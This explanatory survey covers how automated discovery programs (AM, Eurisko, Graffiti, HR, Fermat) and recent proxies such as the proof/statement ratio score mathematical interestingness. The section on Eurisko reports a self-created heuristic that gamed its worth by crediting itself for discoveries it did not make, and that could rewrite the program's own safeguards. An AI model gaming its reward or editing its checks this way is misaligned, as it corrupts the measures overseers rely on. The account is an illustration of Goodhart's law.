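# Measuring mathematical interestingness in automated conjecture and theorem discovery

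## What does it mean to measure mathematical interest?

Automated conjecture and theorem discovery uses computer programs to produce new statements that might be true, proofs of them, and sometimes new definitions. In ordinary automated proving, a person supplies the statement and the program looks for a proof. A discovery program has to come up with its own statements, and true ones are easy to generate, so its users need some way to decide which results to read. Interestingness is how much a statement, proof or definition deserves a mathematician's attention, as distinct from whether it is true. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they compute something they can define exactly, such as the length of a proof, and hope that it correlates with interestingness.

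### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone puts forward as true without a proof. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by an accepted rule from axioms (starting assumptions) or earlier steps. A statement with a proof is a theorem. For example, in the 1630s Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This claim, known as Fermat's Last Theorem, remained a conjecture despite its name until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI system Claude wrote out a proof in Lean, largely on its own, in eleven days.

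Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program, called a proof checker, can check every step. A proof that the checker accepts establishes the statement as written, which may not be the statement the writer had in mind. Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of definitions and theorems. Many people contribute to it, and every theorem in it has a machine-checked proof.

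A very small theorem is enough to show how such a library hangs together. Let the natural numbers be 0 and whatever one reaches from 0 by taking successors, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The theorem 0 + n = n has the zero on the opposite side from the first rule, so it needs its own proof, because we have not yet shown that the order of addition doesn't matter. We prove it by induction, showing that it holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. For 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now suppose 0 + n = n. By the second rule, 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n), which equals S(n) by the supposition. The proof uses the definition of the natural numbers, both rules for addition, and induction. The usual proof that n + m = m + n in turn uses 0 + n = n.

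A dependency graph has a node for every definition and theorem, with an arrow from each to the things it uses. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe Mathlib as a graph of this kind. They note that one theorem can have several proofs, and that a plain graph of all of them would not show which arrows belong to the same proof. They therefore use a hypergraph, in which a single link joins a whole group of premises to a conclusion. A number computed from a library's dependency graph depends on which proof somebody chose to write down, and another proof of the same theorem could give quite a different number.

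### Why truth is not enough

A program can start from n + 0 = n and derive n + 0 + 0 = n, then n + 0 + 0 + 0 = n, and so on without end. Lean would accept a proof of each one. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first theorem-proving programs, described a similarly blind procedure that starts from the axioms and applies every rule in every possible way until it reaches the target theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. Gangloff cites their paper to support the point that a machine could enumerate everything true, and adds that mathematics does not aim to produce such a record.

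Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate how fast true statements can accumulate with what they call the silliest example. A program starts with k true statements, joins every pair of them with "and", then does the same with the results, and so on. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸, reaching k^(2^j) after j steps. Ten starting facts give about ten thousand trillion statements after four steps, each of which just joins sixteen of the original facts, many of them repeats. They compare a discovery program to a space probe, and use the example to show how little of what it finds would interest anyone.

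An obvious fix is to discard whatever follows easily from what the program already has. That removes the strings of zeros and most of the "and" statements. But a library could still fill up with useless facts such as 48,611 × 90,373 = 4,393,121,903, which quite possibly nobody has written down before and which takes a fair number of steps to prove from the rules for addition and multiplication.

Gangloff argues that pure mathematics aims for a small framework of concepts from which one could rebuild existing mathematics, and that a result is interesting if it belongs in that framework. Scientists who need mathematics value it for other reasons, because they want to model, compute or predict something. A measure of interest is therefore always relative to an audience, even when its designers don't name one.

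Pure mathematicians sometimes disagree about what is interesting. Many spent years on Fermat's Last Theorem, but in 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss declined to work on it, saying he could easily write down many similar statements that nobody could prove or refute.

### What there is to judge, and when

When Gauss judged the conjecture, he had only its wording, whatever special cases had been settled, and his own sense of where the question might lead. Mathematicians usually have no more than this when they decide whether a conjecture merits the effort of a proof or a refutation. dlscience (2026), a newsletter that introduced the OpenConjecture dataset, describes a conjecture as a call to the mathematical community to investigate a notable claim. The dataset's first release held 890 conjectures from papers posted over about six weeks, so people alone produce more conjectures than one person could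 follow up.

A judge has more to examine once a theorem is proved, because the proof and everything it uses are available. A theorem's usefulness can also differ from how interesting its statement is. Few people would find 0 + n = n interesting to read, but much of arithmetic depends on it.

Proofs should be judged separately from the theorems they prove. One proof of a theorem may bring in a method that works elsewhere, while another is a long check of cases. Much of what mathematicians admire in Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is the method, and Gauss's complaint that the theorem is an isolated statement does not apply to the method.

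Definitions are an unusual case because they are neither true nor false and have no proof whose length one could measure. "A whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself" and "a whole number that contains the digit 7 and leaves remainder 3 on division by 11" are equally precise. But the first defines the prime numbers, which have an enormous body of theorems about them, while the second, as far as anyone knows, leads to very little. To judge which is more interesting, one has to look at what mathematicians can state and prove with each, which takes time.

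Gangloff separates ex ante features of a result, which one can compute as soon as someone has stated and proved it, from ex post features, which depend on how later results use it. When 0 + n = n enters a library, a program can count the symbols in the statement, the steps in the proof and the definitions behind it. The number of later theorems that use it is zero at that point, as it would be for a worthless theorem. Some years later, that number might be the most informative one available, which makes it useful to someone looking back over a finished library. But a program that is still exploring has to choose which conjecture to try next and which results to show to a person before ex post evidence is available. For a conjecture, it can use only the features of the statement, because there is no proof yet.

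### Proxies, and how to check them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure, as blood pressure does for a patient's health. Common proxies for mathematical interest include the length of a proof relative to its statement, how much a result shortens other mathematics, and a language model's rating. According to Gangloff, most current systems rely on only one proxy.

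Testing a proxy for interestingness requires a record of human judgement to compare it with. Gangloff looks at the theorems that mathematicians single out, such as those that Mathlib's contributors list as main results at the head of a file, or those that have a name. This assumes that the more interesting people find a result, the more likely they are to single it out. That is plausible as a tendency, but the record is itself a proxy. A theorem can be listed because students need it, and an interesting one can be left out because nobody got round to adding it.

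The usual measure of how well a proxy matches such a record is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the proxy ranks a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one. Suppose mathematicians have singled out two theorems from a library of five, which gives six pairs of one selected and one unselected theorem. If the proxy ranks the selected theorem higher in five of the six pairs, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

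A proxy with a high AUROC can still leave a reader with many uninteresting theorems to go through. If 100 of 10,000 theorems are selected and the proxy has an AUROC of 0.9, each selected theorem has on average 990 unselected ones ranked above it. Someone with time for only twenty theorems might find many good ones at the top of the list or hardly any, because the AUROC does not measure where in the ranking the errors fall.

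Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a further problem that directly affects programs that search. It holds that a measure which tracks a quality stops tracking it well once people select or optimise for the measure. Suppose a bus company notices that its better drivers tend to reach the terminus on time, and starts paying a bonus for punctuality. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to drive past stops where passengers are waiting. Arrival times then improve while the service gets worse, and punctuality is no longer a fair sign of good driving.

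The same thing can happen with theorems. Proof length looks like a sensible proxy if interesting theorems tend to have long proofs, but a program rewarded for proof length can raise its score by joining two unrelated theorems with "and", because the combination has a longer proof than either part. This is the crudest of several forms of the failure. The failure also limits what an AUROC can establish. The theorems in a library such as Mathlib come mostly from people who weren't trying to score well on the proxy, so a proxy can rank them well and still be a bad target for a program that tries to maximize its score.

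### More results than readers

Until recently, the question of ranking results mainly concerned the people who built discovery programs. It began to concern many more mathematicians on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an AI model it had not made public. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, links to the GitHub repository openai/math, which held the manuscripts, and puts the computing for the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, citing the repository's description, reported that the manuscripts came from a run in which the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model.

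Some of the early problems concerned correctness. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Proof checking can in principle catch such errors, and by late November Lean proofs covered about 42 percent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

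Sorting the papers by worth was a separate task that Lean could not help with. According to Infobae, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, one of which had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's guide, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), sorts 188 of the papers, about a quarter of the total, by field. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that he had scrolled through long lists of papers before realising he had seen only a fraction of them.

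Woit also had a deeper objection, which is close to Goodhart's law. He argued that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, although a solved problem is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI had pursued the credit. His claim about OpenAI is a guess about motives, but the general worry does not depend on it, since a correct proof that nobody can follow provides an answer but little understanding. Infobae relays one such case from the mathematician Melissa Lee, whose colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

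Even so, readers of this batch had some help in judging how interesting the results were. Many of the papers answer questions that mathematicians already thought worth asking, and a result that settles a famous conjecture is interesting partly because the conjecture is famous. This may not be true of all the papers. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. When a program sets its own questions, whoever runs it needs another way to judge whether the results are interesting.

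## How have discovery programs scored interest?

Programs that set their own questions date back to the 1970s. Their designers had no large record of mathematicians' choices to work from, so they wrote down their own ideas about what makes a concept or conjecture worth pursuing. AM, Graffiti and HR all score interest with hand-written rules or formulas of this kind. In Fermat, a 2025 system, a language model writes the formula and improves it by trial and error towards a target its designers chose.

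### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM at Stanford. It defines concepts, collects examples of them, looks for patterns and prints the patterns as conjectures, but it doesn't prove anything (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). Its 115 starting concepts come mostly from elementary set theory, such as sets, union and equality, and don't include numbers.

AM stores each concept as a record with about 25 slots, which Lenat calls facets. These include definitions, examples, generalisations, conjectures and Worth, a number that serves as AM's proxy for how interesting the concept is. Most slots are empty at first, and a task usually fills one slot of one concept, for example by finding examples of prime numbers. With a couple of hundred concepts there are about 4,000 such tasks, and each takes ten or twenty seconds of computing, so AM can carry out only a small fraction of them. It keeps proposed tasks on an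 agenda and always takes the one with the highest priority.

The proposals come from 242 heuristics, which are if-then rules of thumb. If AM has tried a property on many random inputs and fewer than about one in twenty have it, one heuristic proposes looking for a weaker version, which might be more interesting. In Lenat's illustration, AM tests pairs of random lists for equality and finds 2 equal pairs and 242 unequal ones. The heuristic proposes generalising equality, and the reason is rated at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which is 3 × 242/2 = 363. Generalising equality of sets in this way led AM to the relation "has the same length as", and from there to the natural numbers.

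Several heuristics can propose the same task for different reasons. AM combines the ratings R₁, R₂ and so on with the worth of the action (A), the slot (F) and the concept (C):

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The square root of the sum of the squared ratings is divided by 1000, and the result is capped at 1. Lenat calculates the priority of checking the examples of primes, a task with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root is about 648, so the factor is 0.648. The action is worth 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the bracket is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Multiplying this by 0.648 gives a priority of 408.

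Lenat calls this formula an ad hoc guess that he kept because it worked. He found that its exact form hardly matters, as long as the priority rises with the strength of the reasons and the worth of the concept. In one experiment he made AM alternate between the best task on the agenda and a random one. This slowed the program by only a factor of two, although it no longer looked rational to a person watching. Random choices did little harm because every task on the agenda had some reason to be there. Much of AM's selectivity therefore came from the heuristics that generated tasks, and less from the ranking.

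Other heuristics set the worth of concepts. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a 2000 survey by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, paraphrases several. A concept is interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it, or if all its examples share a rare property. It gains interest if AM has derived it in more than one way, and it is dull if repeated attempts to find examples yield few. A combination of two operations is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither operation has alone.

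AM's route to the prime numbers shows how these scores change during a run. By task 65 the program has the concept of the divisors of a number, and it finds 26 examples, such as the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the number 6. Following a heuristic for examining extreme cases, AM then looks for numbers with very few divisors in task 66. It finds no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with exactly one. It finds 24 numbers with two divisors and no pattern among them. It also finds 11 numbers with three divisors, all of them perfect squares, such as 49, which has the divisors 1, 7 and 49.

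In Task 67, AM takes the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. All of the roots appear to have exactly two divisors, and the converse seems to hold too. AM puts the probability of a coincidence below 0.001 and raises the worth of all three concepts involved: "divisors of" from 300 to 400, numbers with two divisors (the primes) from 100 to 600, and numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700.

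An unexpected link to another concept is a sensible reason to look at the primes more closely. However, the same update leaves the squares of primes with a higher worth than the primes, a ranking that few number theorists would accept. The primes' worth later rises to 800 in the finished record that Lenat prints.

A few tasks later, AM conjectures that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and predicts that this may be very useful. At task 106 it reaches Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and predicts that it will be "cute but useless". Both predictions come from one heuristic. When AM defines a concept by taking extreme cases of an operation, the heuristic adds a note that conjectures linking the concept to that operation are likely to be natural and useful. AM defines primes using extreme cases of "divisors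 of", which is related to multiplication and not to addition. Lenat agreed with AM about Goldbach's conjecture, but it is among the best-known conjectures in mathematics, so a proxy for usefulness would disagree here with any record based on fame among mathematicians.

It is unclear how much of this selection AM did itself. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes AM as acting alone while a person watched and occasionally renamed a concept for their own benefit. In the printed trace, the user renames the numbers with two divisors "Primes" straight after task 67. Colton and colleagues say instead that naming a concept was how the user told AM it was interesting. They count 43 heuristics for rating concepts, 33 of which pass on interest from elsewhere, such as from a closely related concept. One name could therefore influence much of what followed. They also report Lenat's remark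 that the best runs needed a human developer to bring them to fruition.

### Why AM worked, and what Eurisko did with its scores

In one run AM grew from 115 concepts to about 300, and Lenat estimated that about half of the new ones were already well known in mathematics. It did worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. By task 106, it was printing a warning that nothing on the agenda was rated above 200.

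Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance, and according to Colton and colleagues, they also questioned how accurately Lenat had described those techniques. If AM did not work as described, its rediscovery of the primes is weak evidence that general rules about interest can find good concepts.

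In their 1984 reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave the scoring less credit for AM's discoveries. AM stored its definitions as short programs in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to them. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a useful definition often gives another useful one. For instance, making the two inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring. On this account, AM found many interesting concepts partly because small changes were enough to reach many of them. Lenat and Brown also thought AM eventually stopped finding interesting concepts because it could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it entered.

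Neither side could settle the matter by argument. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up with studies of what caused its successes and failures. Lenat had run some experiments, including the one with random tasks, but they did not separate the scores' contribution from the language's. Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

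Lenat built Eurisko to try to remove AM's main limitation. It stores heuristics as it does concepts, each with its own slots and worth, so that the program can create new heuristics, test them and keep the good ones. A heuristic gains worth when it contributes to a valuable discovery.

Lenat's 1983 article on Eurisko describes one of the first heuristics the program created, which soon had nearly the maximum worth. Lenat could not see why at first. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing itself. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the heuristics could change Eurisko's own code, including any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to where they could not modify it. This is an unusually simple case of Goodhart's law, since credit for discoveries was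 a reasonable proxy for a heuristic's value only as long as no heuristic could assign the credit.

### Graffiti and the Dalmatian heuristic

The mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz took a narrower approach with Graffiti, a program from the 1980s that works mainly in graph theory. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. An invariant is a quantity that does not depend on how one draws the graph, such as the number of vertices. Graffiti generates conjectures that one invariant, or a sum of several, is never larger than another. According to Colton and colleagues, the program checks each inequality against a database of graphs, and Fajtlowicz records the inequalities that hold for every graph in the database and that he cannot easily prove.

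The eighteenth conjecture on his public list is typical. It concerns the sum of the number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours and the graph's radius, which is the distance from its most central vertex to the vertex furthest from it. The conjecture is that this sum is at most the largest number of edges at any vertex plus the number of vertices with that many edges. For a ring of five vertices, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5 and the conjectured bound is 2 + 5 = 7.

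Many true inequalities add nothing to the ones already known. Graffiti's Dalmatian heuristic deals with this by keeping a new bound only if there is at least one graph in the database on which it beats every bound already kept for the same quantity. (Colton and colleagues print the test with "less than or equal", which would also accept a tie, but their explanation calls for a strictly stronger bound.)

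A small example uses upper bounds on the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. The database has four graphs: a triangle, a path of three vertices, a ring of five vertices (the 5-cycle), and a star with a central vertex joined to three leaves. The matching number is the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex, and the minimum degree is the smallest number of edges at any vertex.

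| Graph | Independence number | Vertices | Vertices minus 1 | Vertices minus matching number | Vertices minus minimum degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-vertex path | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-cycle | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-leaf star | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four bounds hold for these graphs. Suppose Graffiti has already kept "vertices minus 1". It rejects "number of vertices" because it is larger on every graph. It accepts "vertices minus matching number" because it gives 3 instead of 4 on the 5-cycle, although the two bounds tie on the other three graphs. If "vertices minus minimum degree" comes next, Graffiti accepts it too, because it gives 1 instead of 2 on the triangle.

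The outcome would be different if the last two bounds arrived in the opposite order. With "vertices minus minimum degree" already kept, Graffiti would reject "vertices minus matching number" because it is no better on any of the four graphs. Yet the rejected bound is useful, since on a path of four vertices it gives 2, while "vertices minus minimum degree" gives 3. Whether a bound counts as new therefore depends on what the program found first and which graphs it has stored. Graffiti stores relatively few graphs, only those that have refuted one of its earlier conjectures. This makes each check faster but mistaken rejections more likely.

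The heuristic measures how much a bound adds to existing knowledge, not whether anybody would care about it. An arbitrary formula that is slightly smaller on one known graph would pass. Other parts of Graffiti reduce this problem. It builds its inequalities only from sums of invariants that Fajtlowicz chose because graph theorists already studied them. Many of these invariants take a long time to compute exactly, so bounds on them are useful. A second filter, the beagle heuristic, discards inequalities whose two sides are nearly the same concept, such as "an invariant is at most itself plus 1". When Fajtlowicz asks for conjectures about a special kind of graph, a third filter, the echo heuristic, discards those that also hold for some broader kind.

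By 2000 more than 60 papers in graph theory had investigated Graffiti's conjectures, a record neither AM nor HR had matched. But Fajtlowicz also supplied the invariants, discarded conjectures that were easy to prove and sent promising ones to specialists. The papers show that the program and mathematician worked well together, but they can't show how well the Dalmatian heuristic would have done alone. Randy Davila's more recent program TxGraffiti continues the approach, and a 2025 score called IRIS is a successor to the heuristic.

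### HR and the six criteria

Colton and colleagues developed HR in the late 1990s to invent concepts as well as conjectures, as AM had. HR replaces AM's hundreds of heuristics with ten rules for producing concepts and a few explicit measures for choosing among them. It worked first in group theory and later in number theory and graph theory.

HR stores a concept as a table of examples. The table for divisors lists each number with each of its divisors, and a rule that counts the rows for each number turns it into the table for "number of divisors". One concept can often lead to about twenty new ones, and pairs of concepts to many more, so HR develops the concepts with the highest overall score first. The score is a weighted sum of several measures, with weights that the user chooses:

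- Parsimony is inversely proportional to the size of the concept's table.
- Novelty is inversely proportional to how often HR has already seen the way the concept sorts objects into groups.
- The complexity measure is inversely proportional to the number of older concepts used in constructing the concept, so simpler concepts score higher.

The number of divisors, for example, sorts the numbers from 1 to 10 into the groups {1}, {2, 3, 5, 7}, {4, 9} and {6, 8, 10}. This concept scores low on novelty if many earlier concepts give the same grouping, even if their definitions look quite different.

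When two tables turn out to be identical, HR conjectures that the two definitions are equivalent and passes the conjecture to a theorem prover. It also measures how surprising the equivalence is:

surprisingness = (concepts used in constructing one definition but not both) / (concepts used in constructing either)

HR measures a conjecture's surprisingness by the fraction of concepts that appear in only one of its two definitions. If each definition uses three concepts and they share one, the surprisingness is 4/5. If they share two, it is 2/4. HR scores concepts higher when they appear in surprising conjectures, and this affects what it builds next. Recent systems usually measure surprise as surprisal instead, which depends on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

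Colton and colleagues compare HR with AM, Graffiti and two other programs, and find six kinds of criteria among them. A conjecture should be plausible, meaning that no known example contradicts it, and both concepts and conjectures should be novel. The third criterion is surprisingness, and they report that the mathematician John Conway said a good conjecture should be "outrageous". The applicability of a concept is the proportion of known objects that satisfy it, and the applicability of a conjecture is the proportion that satisfy its conditions. The remaining two criteria are complexity, which includes how easy a result is to understand, and utility, which is how well the result serves a task the user has set.

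The programs agree more on these criteria than on the sign and weight to give each one. The concept of an even prime, for instance, might score low in one program because it has only one example, and high in another because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime. AM gives a low score to concepts with few examples, while HR's parsimony measure favours small tables and therefore tends to favour such concepts.

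The survey also separates immediate measures, which the program computes once, from evolving measures, which change as the theory grows. In HR, a concept's novelty is an evolving measure because it falls whenever another concept gives the same grouping. The distinction between immediate and evolving measures resembles Gangloff's between ex ante and ex post features, but the later results here come from the same program, so they are not evidence that anyone else found the concept useful.

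HR's best results came in number theory, where it found 14 interesting sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences. One of them had already appeared in a 1990 paper, and Colton and colleagues believed that the others were new. HR also found theorems about these sequences. According to one, if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the number of its divisors is also prime. For example, the five divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime.

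These examples are encouraging, but they do not test whether mathematicians find higher-scoring concepts more interesting. Colton and colleagues say that psychological validation is outside the scope of their survey.

### Fermat and EvoAbstract

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, kept HR's general design and tried to learn the scoring formula. Their system combines Fermat, an environment in which a program can build a mathematical theory, with EvoAbstract, which searches for a good way to score what the program builds.

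The state of Fermat is a dependency graph of the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far. Each action either creates a definition or conjecture from existing ones, or tries to prove or refute a conjecture. Nine rules produce definitions and four produce conjectures. One rule repeats an operation, which turns "the next number" into addition and addition into multiplication. Another turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Counting the values of x for each y gives the number of divisors, and requiring this number to be 2 gives the primes, much as in AM.

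An interestingness measure in Fermat is a short Python program that takes an entity (a definition, conjecture or theorem) and the current graph, and returns a number. At each step, Fermat scores the existing definitions and uses the scores to sample some of them. It then tries out a selection of actions on them, scores what each action would produce, and chooses the next action by score, so different measures lead to different theories.

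EvoAbstract improves the measure as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives several scoring programs that have done well and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides 16 runs of Fermat, and its result is the average reward over those runs.
3. Good programs join one of four separate populations, which supply the examples for later rounds.
4. Every eight rounds, the language model looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and saves them in a library for later programs to call.

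The search runs for 64 rounds. Without the fourth step, it is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran for comparison. They also tested random choice, several measures adapted from HR, and 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt each, without feedback.

The tests used three starting points. The first had only zero, "the next number" and equality. The second added basic arithmetic and divisibility. The third was a finite field, a system of 27 numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and the reward was the number of entities it found from a fixed list of known mathematics, with 180 entries for number theory and 67 for the finite field.

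| Measure | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | 27-element field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal mix of HR measures | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average program | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
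| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The figures for FunSearch and EvoAbstract average the best programs from four searches, so the fair comparison is with the best program from GPT-4o. The evolved programs still find more than twice as many entries as that program when they start from basic arithmetic or the finite field. Their advantage is small when they start from zero and "next number". EvoAbstract is ahead of FunSearch on only one starting point, by 1.57 entries, and its four searches there have a standard deviation of 10.5, so the results give little reason to prefer it. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the code library helped early on but later seemed to limit the language model to familiar patterns.

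Comprehensibility, defined as 1 divided by the number of steps used to construct an entity, does best among the hand-written measures. This result may reflect the test more than mathematical interest, since a 60-second run can reach only the simpler entries on the list, and a preference for short constructions keeps Fermat near them. The average GPT-4o program does little better than random choice. Tsoukalas and colleagues print one that rewards entities for long constructions and many links, and it steers Fermat towards increasingly convoluted objects.

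The result for novelty is hard to interpret. The formula in the paper divides the number of entities with the same examples by the total number of entities, so an entity that duplicates many others scores higher, whereas HR's novelty measure gives it a lower score. If the code follows the printed formula, the poor result is not evidence against novelty as HR defined it. Tsoukalas and colleagues also define a productivity measure, the share of entities built using a given entity, but do not report results for it.

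The best EvoAbstract program for the first starting point starts with a weighted sum of ten quantities. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to "influence", the number of entities that come before or after the scored entity in the graph, relative to the size of the theory. Construction depth and direct links get 0.15 each. Smaller weights go to factors such as age, whether the entity has a proof, and how many different rules went into making it. The program then multiplies the total by 1.3 for a definition and by 1.2 for a conjecture.

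The labels on these quantities can mislead. "Uniqueness" counts the examples of a concept that are not also counterexamples, then divides by the number of examples plus 1. No object can be both, so a concept with k examples scores k/(k + 1). The score rises with the number of examples and does not compare the concept with any other. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved readable programs so that people could learn from them what makes discovery fruitful, but a reader has to check what the code computes before drawing lessons from its labels.

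The evolved programs are also only as good as the reward, which is a proxy for interestingness. It counts rediscoveries of mathematics that people have already singled out, mostly from an introductory textbook, so a new concept earns nothing, however interesting it might be. The list of rewarded concepts also deliberately includes redundant entries so that a program is rewarded whichever route it takes to a concept. For example, Fermat can reach the even numbers by fixing the divisor at 2 or by checking whether a number is twice another number, and a run that does both can earn two points. An average of 24 entries may therefore represent fewer than 24 distinct concepts.

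Using the evolved measures, Fermat starts from zero and "next number" and reaches addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. With basic arithmetic supplied, it also finds powers and the primes. But by the time it has the primes, the graph is so large that useful actions involving them are hard to find among the rest. It finds few of the listed conjectures in any setting. In the finite field, it defines the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but never conjectures that the result is always zero. Tsoukalas and colleagues also report that the best measures rate equality too highly. Equality is important early on, but the high rating keeps Fermat returning to it, which fills the theory with redundant or vacuous statements.

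## Is a short statement with a long proof a sign of interest?

The proof/statement ratio is much simpler than the scoring formulas in HR or Fermat. It divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, so a theorem scores high if it takes few words to state and a lot of work to prove. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, propose it as one measure of interest that could guide AI agents exploring mathematics:

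I₀ = (length of the proof) / (length of the statement)

Aksenov and colleagues call this deductive compression, because the short statement stands in for a long argument. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but Wiles's proof ran to more than a hundred pages in print. They expect formal versions of such landmark results to have exceptional ratios of proof length to statement length.

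Using the ratio of proof length to statement length also prevents a program from benefiting from the crudest way of inflating proof length, which is to join two unrelated theorems with "and". Suppose one theorem has a 300-symbol proof and a 10-symbol statement, for a ratio of 30, and another has a 100-symbol proof and a 20-symbol statement, for a ratio of 5. Joining them gives a proof of about 400 symbols and a statement of about 30, for a ratio of about 13. The combined ratio always lies between the two original ones, so a program gains nothing by attaching a theorem with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio.

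The ratio is an ex ante measure, but computing it requires a proof, so it can't be used to score conjectures. It is also of little use for definitions, because Aksenov and colleagues give a score of 0 to library entries with no body, such as the declaration of a new kind of structure.

Patel, Rammal, Hayat, Munos and Kempe use the ratio as their only criterion in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026). According to Gangloff, they validate it against how much a theorem shortens the rest of the library when other results can cite it. Agreement between the two measures would suggest that the ratio reflects more than long-windedness. But both are proxies, and a theorem could score well on both without any mathematician caring about it.

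Gangloff also reports, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge, that the ratio doesn't measure whether a result connects distant fields. Two theorems can have the same ratio even if one stays within graph theory and the other uses geometry to solve a problem about whole numbers. Gangloff added the distance between fields to a larger set of features that includes the ratio, but this did not improve predictions of which Mathlib theorems people single out. Distance may still matter, because Gangloff could measure it only after the connections had been made, when a much-used connection already makes two fields look close.

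Aksenov and colleagues report that the theorems with high ratios in Mathlib include deep results in algebraic geometry and category theory, but they leave a systematic comparison with human judgement to others. Gangloff made that comparison and found that the ratio alone had an AUROC of just under 0.7, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

### How long is a proof?

The formula does not specify how to measure a proof that uses earlier results. Aksenov and colleagues count a cited lemma as a single name. Suppose a theorem has a 20-symbol statement and a 60-symbol proof, giving a ratio of 3, and one of those 60 symbols is the name of a lemma whose own proof takes 600. Replacing the name with the lemma's proof would lengthen the theorem's proof to 659 symbols and raise the ratio to about 33. The mathematics is the same either way, so the score depends partly on how the author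 divided the proof into lemmas.

Mathlib's contributors split their work into many short entries. Aksenov and colleagues found that the median entry is roughly 50 to 120 tokens long (a token is a name or symbol) at every depth, from just above the basic definitions to hundreds of layers of earlier results. One theorem about integration has only 9 tokens, so its ratio of proof length to statement length can't be more than 9, even though writing out everything it relies on would take about 2 × 10⁵⁴ primitive symbols.

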